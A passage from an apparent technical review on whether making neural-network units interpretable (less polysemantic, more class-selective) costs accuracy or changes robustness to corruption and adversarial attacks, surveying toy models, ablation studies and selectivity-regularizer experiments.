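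Both mechanisms could operate in the same network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. Elimadi trained toy networks with 20 dimensions on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, even where ordinary training kept all 100. However, "fragile" here means weak. The strong features were 30 times as large and so counted 900 times as much in the squared error, which means that dropping the weak ones also added by far the least error. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests another connection, that some fragile features respond to small, meaningless-looking patterns that are entangled with patterns people recognise.

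Fragile features don't account for every attack. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use them, and a new network can't learn the real classes from these examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Interference that depends on how one network arranges its features might produce attacks like these, but nobody has shown that it does.

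### Why adversarially trained networks look interpretable

An older paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), also links robustness with interpretability. It compared units in the last layer before the class scores in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers started from a photograph or random noise and adjusted the pixels to maximise one unit's activation. The resulting pictures usually looked meaningless for ordinary networks, but showed recognisable things, such as stripes or red limbs, for adversarially trained ones. A given unit in these networks produced the same thing from different starting pictures, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that thing.

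In another test, researchers adjusted one picture until its activations in this layer matched those of a second picture. With an ordinary network, the adjusted picture still looked like the first one, but with an adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the second. Similar activations in the adversarially trained network therefore seem to indicate similar content.

These comparisons are based on looking at examples, not on a score for interpretability. The method also follows the network's gradients, which adversarial training changes directly, so the clearer pictures could partly reflect that change rather than units with fewer meanings. And the experiment shows that training for robustness makes units look more interpretable, but it doesn't test whether making units more interpretable improves robustness.

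Engstrom and colleagues' own explanation is that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too has to rely on features more like the ones people use. This explanation doesn't involve superposition. Superposition can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to estimate that number, and found that adversarial training lowered it in narrow networks and on harder tasks but raised it in wide networks on easier ones.

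### Separated features and wrong labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, make a separate argument that interpretable units make models more robust to noise, especially wrong training labels. They suggest that when each unit represents only one concept, a classifier trained on those units is less able to fit the noise.

Their mathematical example has two features, x_1 and x_2, and one unit. Each feature is zero 20% of the time and otherwise takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The label says whether x_1 is the larger. A monosemantic unit passes on x_1 alone, and a polysemantic unit passes on x_1 − x_2. To measure how well a unit separates the two classes, Zhang and colleagues divide the difference between the class means by the product of the two classes' standard deviations:

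J = |μ_1 − μ_0| / (σ_1 σ_0)

With correct labels, the polysemantic unit is better, with a J of about 10.2 compared with 6.2, because the label depends on both features. Wrong labels put examples from one class into the other, which widens the spread within each. This effect is greater for the polysemantic unit because its classes are further apart. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, both units have a J of about 2.1. At 40%, the monosemantic unit is slightly better, with a J of 0.77 compared with 0.72. Zhang and colleagues prove that wrong labels always reduce the polysemantic unit's J by at least as large a proportion as the monosemantic unit's, and that the monosemantic unit is at least as good when 25% or more of the labels are wrong.

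The claim about 25% depends on the scale of the units' outputs. Halving a unit's output doubles its J but doesn't change how accurately a linear classifier can use the unit. The polysemantic unit's values range from −1 to 1, twice the range of the monosemantic unit's. With its values halved to match, the polysemantic unit stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The claim about proportional losses doesn't depend on scale, but it only means that the polysemantic unit loses more of a larger advantage. J also describes the classes as a whole, so it leaves out overfitting to a limited number of examples, which the argument is supposed to explain.

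Zhang and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and their experiments support the idea better than the proof does. In a toy network with 40 features and 20 dimensions, superposed features gave higher accuracy on clean data, but features without superposition did better when 90% of the training labels were wrong or the test inputs were noisy. In an image classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, the most accurate class, "boathouse", relied most on a unit whose strongest examples all came from that class, while the least accurate, "jeans", relied on a unit with examples from several classes. This comparison doesn't show that mixed units lowered the accuracy. Jeans appear in pictures of many other things, which could both make the class hard to recognise and make its units mixed.

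## The case that there is no fixed trade-off

A third position is that making units interpretable has no fixed effect on accuracy, robustness or capability. Two networks can compute the same function with very different units, some polysemantic units add nothing to capability, and training can sometimes avoid them without losing accuracy. On this view, when a method lowers accuracy or raises robustness, the change comes from that particular method rather than from interpretability itself.

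### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer has one unit for dogs, with output d, and another for wheels, with output w. Rotating these outputs by 45 degrees gives two new values:

r_1 = (d + w)/√2  and  r_2 = (w − d)/√2

A dog at strength 1 now produces 0.71 and −0.71, and a wheel at strength 1 produces 0.71 and 0.71, so each value responds to both dogs and wheels. But the rotation loses no information, because the original values are still recoverable as d = (r_1 − r_2)/√2 and w = (r_1 + r_2)/√2. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the rest of the network works as before.

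The same trick works for a layer of any size. Let f(x) be the layer's output on input x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the whole network computes g(f(x)). If Q is a rotation and Qᵀ undoes it, the altered network computes

g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

The two networks give the same output for every input, including noisy images and images altered by an attacker, so they have the same clean accuracy, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness.

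Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise places, then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. The number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. When they applied the rotation gradually, the number decreased as the rotation grew.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If that were true in general, a rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not how many did. In the experiment, the number fell to about a fifth of the original, which suggests that training had aligned some concepts with individual units. Since some detectors remained after the rotation, some matches between units and concepts don't require any special alignment.

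Zhou, Sun and colleagues later found that the network also depends on these units more than on random directions. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), they switched off one unit at a time and measured the accuracy on each class. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. When they instead rotated the layer, removed one random direction at a time and rotated it back, the damage to any single class was generally smaller. Ordinary training can therefore produce some specialised units without a penalty that encourages them.

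The rotation argument proves that accuracy and robustness don't determine how interpretable a network's units are. But it only shows how to make units less interpretable without reducing accuracy or robustness. Using a rotation to make them more interpretable may be impossible, because a rotation preserves the angles between features. If a layer has more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

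The argument also does not establish which of many equivalent networks training will find. A penalty that favours interpretable units could cause the network to learn a different function, with different accuracy. The rotated network is unusual, too, because it rotates its values and then immediately rotates them back. Applying a ReLU between the two rotations would change what the network computes.

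The argument rules out the claim that aligning features with units is enough to make a network robust. It doesn't count against the superposition account of adversarial examples, because a rotation leaves the overlaps between features unchanged.

Comparisons between separately trained networks provide weaker evidence that accuracy and interpretability can rise together. Bau and colleagues fed the last convolutional layer of each of several networks into a simple classifier of human actions in photographs. Layers with more object detectors tended to give higher accuracy. But the layer that gave the highest accuracy came from a network trained on ImageNet, even though the same design had more object detectors when trained on pictures of places. The networks also differed in design and training task, so the detectors may not have caused the higher accuracy.

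### Polysemantic units that arise by accident

Polysemantic units can form even when a network has plenty of units, so removing them may not always require more units or fewer features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) use the term incidental polysemanticity for cases caused by random starting weights. Each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one unit than to the others, and training can amplify this lead until that unit alone represents the feature. Two features that have their strongest starting connection to the same unit can therefore end up sharing it.

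Lecomte and colleagues study this in a small network that has to reproduce its input. It has n features and m units, with m at least as large as n, and the training examples contain only one feature at a time. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the activations and so favours sparse ones. Let w be the size of one of a feature's weights, S the sum of the squares of all that feature's weights, and λ the strength of the penalty. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the weight changes at the rate

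(1 − S)w − λ

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty pulls every weight down equally. For example, with S = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. As S approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights until only one remains.

Two features have the same leading unit with probability 1/m. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, there are about n²/2m such collisions. In about half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so each feature falsely activates the other's output, and at least one of them has to move to another unit. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, as in the two-feature example, and the ReLU at the output tells the features apart. Since the two features never occur together in training, this arrangement produces no errors, and nothing pushes them onto separate units.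 The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about

n²/4m

With 256 features and 256 units, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic units, a quarter of the layer. With 4,096 units, it still predicts four. Experiments across this range of widths matched the formula fairly well.

Without the L1 penalty, the network's axes would have no special role, and each feature would generally be spread over many units. The penalty makes each feature settle on one unit, so most of the units in use become monosemantic, but the accidental sharing becomes permanent. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* identifies noise inside the network as another cause of polysemanticity. Noise can also encourage sparse activations, because a ReLU unit whose input is well below zero stays off when noise shifts that input slightly.

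Separating the features in this network would not raise the loss, but doing it only by adding units would take a lot of them. By the formula, a network with 256 features needs more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number of polysemantic units below one. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a post on the same research, suggests changing the course of training instead. One could duplicate a polysemantic unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy specialises in one feature.

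The post reports no test of this remedy, but a related method has worked. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Kong and colleagues split units into several smaller ones with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this made the units less polysemantic and improved accuracy, especially where each unit had represented many features. The method also improved accuracy in image classifiers. Random splits worked nearly as well as deliberate ones, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing which connections to separate.

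A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing a unit would cause errors, and training might move them to separate units. The researchers agreed that this assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely coincide. They also left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental.

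Some apparent polysemanticity in language models may come from words that have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a unit for several concepts may share a word. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers might just be detecting the word. Counting such units as polysemantic would exaggerate how much capability depends on unrelated features sharing units.

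### More monosemantic units at equal loss

Training can also lead to any of several solutions that perform equally well but have very different units. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) demonstrated this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* with a network that recovers features from a compressed input. There were 512 features, each active one time in 64, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed them into 64 numbers. The network passed those numbers through a layer of 1,024 ReLU units and had to output the strengths of all 512 features.

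Jermyn and colleagues found that networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. To test each unit, they switched on the features one at a time and counted the unit as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the remaining four had units that were nearly monosemantic.

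The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, which filter out interference, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. In one network, a monosemantic unit stayed off until its feature reached a strength of about 0.4.

Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training towards monosemantic units:

1. They started the biases at around −1 instead of around 0. At this point no unit was active, so the network couldn't learn.
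2. They gradually shrank the biases towards zero until units began to respond and learning started.
3. They stopped shrinking the biases for the second half of training, so that the final network would minimise the original loss.

Starting the networks with negative biases made them highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on activations could make the units similarly monosemantic, but too strong a penalty raised the loss. The networks that started with negative biases still had 65 polysemantic units, which together made a small linear adjustment to all the outputs.

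In this experiment, the effect of starting from negative biases on loss depended on the layer's width. With 16 to 128 units, it made no visible difference. With 256 to 512 units, it made the loss slightly worse, and with more than 512, slightly better. Once there were more units than features, the network could give every feature its own unit.

Monosemantic units also became less common once about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none remained at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions.

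Jermyn and colleagues call their method somewhat fragile. The biases have to shrink slowly relative to how fast the network learns, and the best rate varies between tasks. When the network had to output absolute values, more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but starting from negative biases wasn't enough to produce them reliably. Training also needed a high learning rate or biases that shrank more slowly, and shrinking them very slowly makes training take much longer.

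Extra width also requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation in wide layers by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computing. Bau and colleagues found that extra width could produce more interpretable units in a larger network, AlexNet. They tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units and replaced the dense layers after it with a simpler readout. The new network had many more concept detectors, and its accuracy was only half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to as many as 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

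The toy experiment's task also favours monosemantic units, because each feature has its own output. A real classifier may need many intermediate features that correspond to no single output and that nobody can list in advance. Equal loss on ordinary inputs doesn't imply equal robustness. Jermyn and colleagues didn't test attacks, and an attacker might exploit the fact that the 512 features still overlap in the 64 input numbers.

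### Rudin's objection to assuming a cost

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which people outside research on units often assume. One of its examples is a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart contains no data, and its axes have no units of measurement.

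Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data whose inputs already have clear meanings, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. On such data, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. For example, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information.

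Interpretability can improve accuracy by helping people find mistakes. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the models let the researchers correct the data and some false assumptions about it, which significantly improved the predictions. The most accurate models they found were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

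These examples don't show that a neural network that starts from pixels or word fragments can have interpretable units without losing performance. Such a network has to construct its own concepts, and it may be able to represent only a limited number of them. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

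Rudin's criticism of unfair comparisons also applies to training interpretable units. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would not show that interpretability caused the difference in performance. Similarly, if a new method for training interpretable units performs worse than a standard method that engineers have refined for years, that refinement may explain part of the gap. Lecomte and colleagues call for researchers to measure the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity directly.

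### Questions that divide the three positions

The three positions lead to different expectations on four questions:

- Does class selectivity hurt accuracy? If networks need shared units, pushing each unit towards a single class should lower accuracy. If there is no fixed trade-off, the result should depend on the layer and on how hard the training pushes. Researchers can test this by training the same network with different settings of a selectivity regularizer.
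- Does superposition cause vulnerability to attack? A clear test would change how much the features overlap while keeping the features and the clean accuracy the same. Otherwise, a network might become more robust because it has lost its fragile features rather than because it has less interference.
- Do the gains survive outside small tests? In a toy model, researchers know every feature and can check every unit against all of them. In a large network, they have to estimate the features, and a unit that looks monosemantic on the examples they check may respond to something else as well.
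- Does the cost shrink with scale? Larger networks have more units, so sharing might become less necessary. But they may also learn more rare features, which would keep units scarce. A method that doubles the computing needed at every size would be much easier for developers to accept than one whose cost multiplies as models grow.

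## What happens when units are pushed towards or away from single classes

The simplest way to test whether an image classifier needs class-selective units is to switch some of them off after training (ablation). Two 2018 papers used this method and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Later experiments changed selectivity during training instead. They suggest that networks need much less class selectivity than they usually learn, and that increasing it lowers their accuracy but makes them harder to attack.

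### The ablation dispute

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend more on class-selective units by setting the output of one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the loss rose on test data. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to raise the loss less than removing unselective ones. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others.

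The size of a unit's weights is a better guide to its importance than its class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues found that weight size was uncorrelated with class selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a test that disturbed the weights of different groups of units in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, disturbing the 10% of units with the largest weights cut accuracy sharply, while disturbing the other groups made almost no difference. On another dataset, disturbing the 10% with the smallest weights by a fixed amount also seriously reduced accuracy, perhaps because the disturbance was large relative to those weights.

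Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work. Zhou and colleagues replied that the effect of selective units is hard to see in overall accuracy. Removing the "bed" unit lowered their network's accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, but because youth hostels are only one of 365 kinds of place, that drop accounts for 0.06 (23/365) of the 0.2 points lost overall. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on pictures of waterfalls by 50 points.

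For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. After ten removals, accuracy on that class had fallen by more than 40 points on average, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

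The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more class-selective unit reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it reduces accuracy more on the class most affected. A unit's class selectivity predicted the damage to that class better than its match with a visual concept did, which suggests that concept detectors often help with several classes.

Units chosen for their role in one class can matter more to other classes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a case in which switching off 20% of the units, selected for one class, raised accuracy on that class by 5 points and lowered average accuracy on the other classes by 82 points.

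### Why ablation can't settle the question

Ablation shows how much a finished network depends on a unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. It can also make selective units look less important than they are. If two units both detect beds, removing either one may do no harm because the other still works. Leavitt and Morcos point to a 2018 study in which Amjad and colleagues removed single units and got results that agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. But when they removed groups of units, they found signs that selectivity helps.

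Ablation can also make selective units look more important than they are. Training adjusted all the other weights with the bed unit in place, so the network never learned to work without it. A network that couldn't form a bed detector might have learned to recognise youth hostels equally well from a combination of unselective units. Testing this requires changing how the network is trained.

### Changing selectivity during training

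Leavitt and Morcos did so by adding a selectivity regularizer to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean SI

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for a classifier, and is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Mean SI is the average class selectivity index over the network's units, and α sets the direction and strength of the push. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. For example, with α = −1, a network with a mean selectivity of 0.35 has 0.35 added to its loss. Training can reduce selectivity to 0.22 even if cross-entropy rises by almost 0.13, because the total loss still falls. A rise of 0.13 is equivalent to giving the correct class about 12% less probability on every picture.

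They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and two other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For each value of α they trained 20 networks from different random starting points. They did not apply the regularizer to the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

| Network and data | Usual mean selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
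|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at α = −1. The 95% confidence intervals were less than 0.2 points either side, and every value of α from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy, so the gain wasn't due to chance or to picking one lucky setting. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity at best left accuracy unchanged. Even in ResNet18, accuracy fell below its usual level once mean selectivity dropped under about 0.10.

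Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. In all three networks, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. In ResNet18, it was about 25% at α = 5. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave networks close to the highest selectivity they can have without losing accuracy.

This supports the view that forcing units to specialise reduces capability, but the reduction isn't proportional to selectivity. ResNet18 was about equally accurate at selectivities of 0.35 and 0.12, and more accurate in between.

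Leavitt and Morcos checked whether something other than selectivity caused the losses:

- **Dead units.** Promoting selectivity in ResNet20 left many units that never responded to anything, which reduces the network's effective size. Replacing the ReLU with a version that lets some negative signal through eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed.
- **Rarely active units.** A unit can get a high index by staying silent on nearly all pictures. But at α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points, most of its units still responded to over 80% of pictures.
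- **The choice of index.** The regularizer also shifted a different measure of selectivity, the share of a unit's strongest-activating pictures that belong to one class. On this measure, the effect became less consistent when the push towards selectivity in ResNet20 was strong.

The effects also varied with depth. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Reducing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of settings, and made ResNet20 worse. Promoting selectivity in either set of layers did immediate harm. The harm in the last layers is surprising because they feed an output layer that has to separate the classes.

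The regularizer can also slow training. Without it, ResNet18 typically took 35 epochs, or passes through the training data, to reach 95% of its best accuracy. With α between −2 and 1, it took up to 51 epochs, and at more extreme values training took even longer or gave erratic results. Gaining accuracy by reducing selectivity may therefore take more computation.

### Checking for hidden selectivity

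A network could satisfy the penalty on selectivity without really giving it up, by mixing its units as in the earlier rotation example. If dogs and wheels are the only classes, it could replace a dog unit d and a wheel unit w, each with a selectivity of 1, with

u_1 = 2d + w  and  u_2 = d + 2w

Each new unit has an activation of 2 for one class and 1 for the other, so its selectivity is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The next layer can still calculate d as (2u_1 − u_2)/3.

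Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. One was canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two layers differ after allowing for any linear remixing of their units. By this measure, the two layers in the example are identical. Real networks trained against selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than they did from each other. This held at every regularization strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18, so the regularizer changed what the layers represent and not only how they spread it over units.

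The other test searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was almost the same at every setting. These layers apparently kept class information in some combination of their units even when the individual units became less selective.

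### Damaged pictures and attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same regularizer to study robustness and added ResNet50 to the networks tested. Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. ResNet18's average accuracy on the standard corruptions rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2. Raising selectivity made little difference up to α = 1, but accuracy fell beyond that.

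Better accuracy on clean pictures explains only part of the gain. Clean accuracy at α = −2 was at most 53.6%, so accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from about 26% to at least 32% of clean accuracy. These shares are approximate because the clean and corrupted tests use different photographs. The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, in percentage points, also shrank slightly. ResNet18 improved on all 15 kinds of corruption and ResNet50 on 14 of them. ResNet20 was tested on a set of 19 kinds based on CIFAR-10 and improved on 14.

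Selectivity had the opposite effect under adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent. When the attacks were very weak, networks with low selectivity did best because they were more accurate to begin with. As the attacks became stronger, networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy and overtook the others. The paper's abstract, figures and the rest of its discussion show that higher selectivity makes networks harder to attack, although one sentence in the results section states the relationship backwards. The pattern was less regular for the two most selective versions of ResNet20, which had already lost a lot of accuracy on clean pictures.

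Training for robustness also changed selectivity. After excluding the dead units that adversarial training produced, Leavitt and Morcos found that this training raised selectivity, and that longer attacks during training raised it further. AugMix, which improves robustness to corruption by training a network on random mixtures of altered versions of each picture, lowered selectivity about as much as regularizing with α = −0.1 or −0.2. These results make it less likely that the link between selectivity and robustness is an artifact of the regularizer.

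Neither direction improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Leavitt and Morcos tested ResNet18 and ResNet50 on 2,957 of these photographs, from the 74 classes that also appear in Tiny ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Each network's accuracy was similar at every value of α. Selectivity did, however, affect how the networks handled added noise and deliberate attacks.

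### Why the two kinds of robustness diverge

Part of the explanation is how strongly a network reacts to small changes. The Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how much each output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the outputs is approximately

change in outputs ≈ J δ

where J is the Jacobian. The larger the numbers in J, the more an attacker can achieve with a perturbation of a given size. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with higher selectivity had smaller Jacobians, so their outputs were more stable.

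A small Jacobian isn't always good, because a network that gave the same output for every picture would have a Jacobian of zero and be stable but useless. The most selective networks were also the least accurate on clean pictures, so some of their stability could have come from responding less to everything. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also classified more of the strongly attacked pictures correctly.

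Selective networks don't also do better on damaged pictures, though their stability alone would suggest they should. To understand why, Leavitt and Morcos measured how strongly each unit reacts to small changes in the input. In networks with high selectivity, this varied widely between units, and between pictures for the same unit. In networks with low selectivity, the units were easier to disturb on average but varied less, so an attacker can count on more of them to respond.

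They also measured how many dimensions each layer uses, by counting how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in its activations. Early layers used more dimensions when selectivity was low. The researchers then did the same count on the differences between each layer's activations on altered and clean pictures. Attacks changed activations along more dimensions than ordinary corruption did, and both affected more dimensions when selectivity was low. The researchers suggest that using more dimensions gives an attacker more ways to influence the network, while ordinary corruption mostly misses the directions that matter.

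Spreading information over many units may also help against noise because, as with interference, random disturbances mostly cancel, while an attacker can make them all push in the same direction. But real corruption doesn't affect units independently, so less of it would cancel.

These explanations are correlational. The regularizer changed selectivity, the Jacobian and the number of dimensions together, so the experiments can't show which caused the change in robustness. They also don't measure how much features overlap, so they can't show whether the selective networks resisted attack because they had less superposition.

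### How strong were the attacks?

Gradient masking could have made selective networks look robust. To check, Leavitt and Morcos created attacks using networks trained without the regularizer and tested them on the regularized networks, so the attacks did not use the gradients of the network being tested. Under strong attacks, high-selectivity networks still did better than low-selectivity ones, and they concluded that gradient masking does not fully explain the result.

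The check does not rule out a partial explanation. An attack designed for one network usually works less well on another, so it can miss weaknesses that a direct attack on the selective network would find. It would have been useful to also test an attack that queries the network without using gradients.

The projected gradient descent attack was also mild. It allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255 of its range, but each step moved a pixel by only 0.0001. Over the 40 steps used to measure dimensions, a pixel could have moved by at most 0.004, or about one of its 256 brightness levels. Reaching the limit would have taken more than 600 steps. The fast gradient sign method avoids this problem because it makes its whole change in one step, but a single step is easier to resist than a long search. The experiments provide good evidence that selectivity affects resistance to these attacks,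 but much weaker evidence that it would protect a network from a determined attacker.

### Selectivity early in training

If networks need so little class selectivity, why do they learn it? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50 on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

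The next experiment penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, with a strong α of −20. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training and had not recovered after 60 epochs. When it began after five epochs, the network was almost as accurate as usual. Starting after one epoch gave similar results, so the first epoch was the sensitive period. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty began at the start than when it began after five epochs. A much weaker penalty, α = −1, made little difference to ResNet-50 even from the start.

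Ranadive and colleagues describe early selectivity as critical for successful training, but another of their results weakens that claim. When they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, whereas keeping the penalty on throughout training did lasting harm. A network can therefore miss the early peak in selectivity and still learn well if it can become selective later.

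They suggest that selective units offer a crude shortcut at the start of training. At that stage, the early and late layers represent pictures in similar ways, so late layers can use whatever class information the early ones have found. As training continues, the layers become less alike and the network relies less on the shortcut. Switching off selective units in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, which fits this account. But switching off random units in those layers did even more damage at every stage.

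Promoting selectivity didn't help even during the period when it seemed most useful. Ranadive and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 20, and all of them made the network worse. They applied these values for the first four epochs or, at the lower values, for only the first epoch.

ImageNet's size makes the regularizer harder to use. Leavitt and Morcos recalculated the selectivity index on each batch of training pictures. Their batches for Tiny ImageNet contained 4,096 pictures, or about 20 from each class. The standard batches for ResNet-50 contained 256 pictures, which can cover at most about a quarter of ImageNet's classes. An index calculated from such batches would have been a noisy estimate of the units' selectivity.

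### Selectivity for features other than classes

All these experiments used image classifiers, most of them small by current standards, and none tested whether training changed how well people could understand the units. Class selectivity is a particularly poor guide to interpretability in early layers, where units such as curve detectors respond to pictures of almost any class. Pushing such a unit towards one class could make it less useful and no easier to understand. The drop in performance from promoting selectivity in the first three layers therefore doesn't show that making units there interpretable would reduce performance.

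Selectivity for simpler features may have different effects. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita of units that respond to edges at a particular angle. Networks with more of this selectivity tended to do better on new pictures, and removing the most angle-selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing others, but Donnelly and Roegiest found unclear effects from removing a well-known unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative.

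### Tests in transformers

Language models have no fixed set of classes in their hidden layers, so researchers have used other measures of specialisation. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their units are monosemantic, and that training should therefore discourage such units. It also proves that the obvious method, blocking monosemantic units whenever they activate, makes the network more monosemantic.

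*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applied a revised method to Pythia, a family of pretrained open language models. The models became less monosemantic by the method's own score, especially the larger ones. Performance improved most when the method acted on the middle layers, which were already the least monosemantic. This resembles the gain from reducing selectivity in ResNet18. However, better task scores don't establish that monosemantic units were limiting performance, because the method also changes training in other ways. Its monosemanticity score also doesn't measure whether a person can predict what a unit responds to.

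The same work found that Pythia models become less monosemantic as they grow. Dravid and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they divided units into two groups, Rosetta neurons and the rest. Rosetta neurons are units in separately trained models that are each other's closest match, meaning that their activations rise and fall together on the same inputs. The comparisons covered language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion.

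The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of units to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times the units has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so the fraction of units that are Rosetta neurons falls by about 60%. These shared units became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed unselective. Average selectivity could fall as models grow, while a minority of units become easier to interpret.

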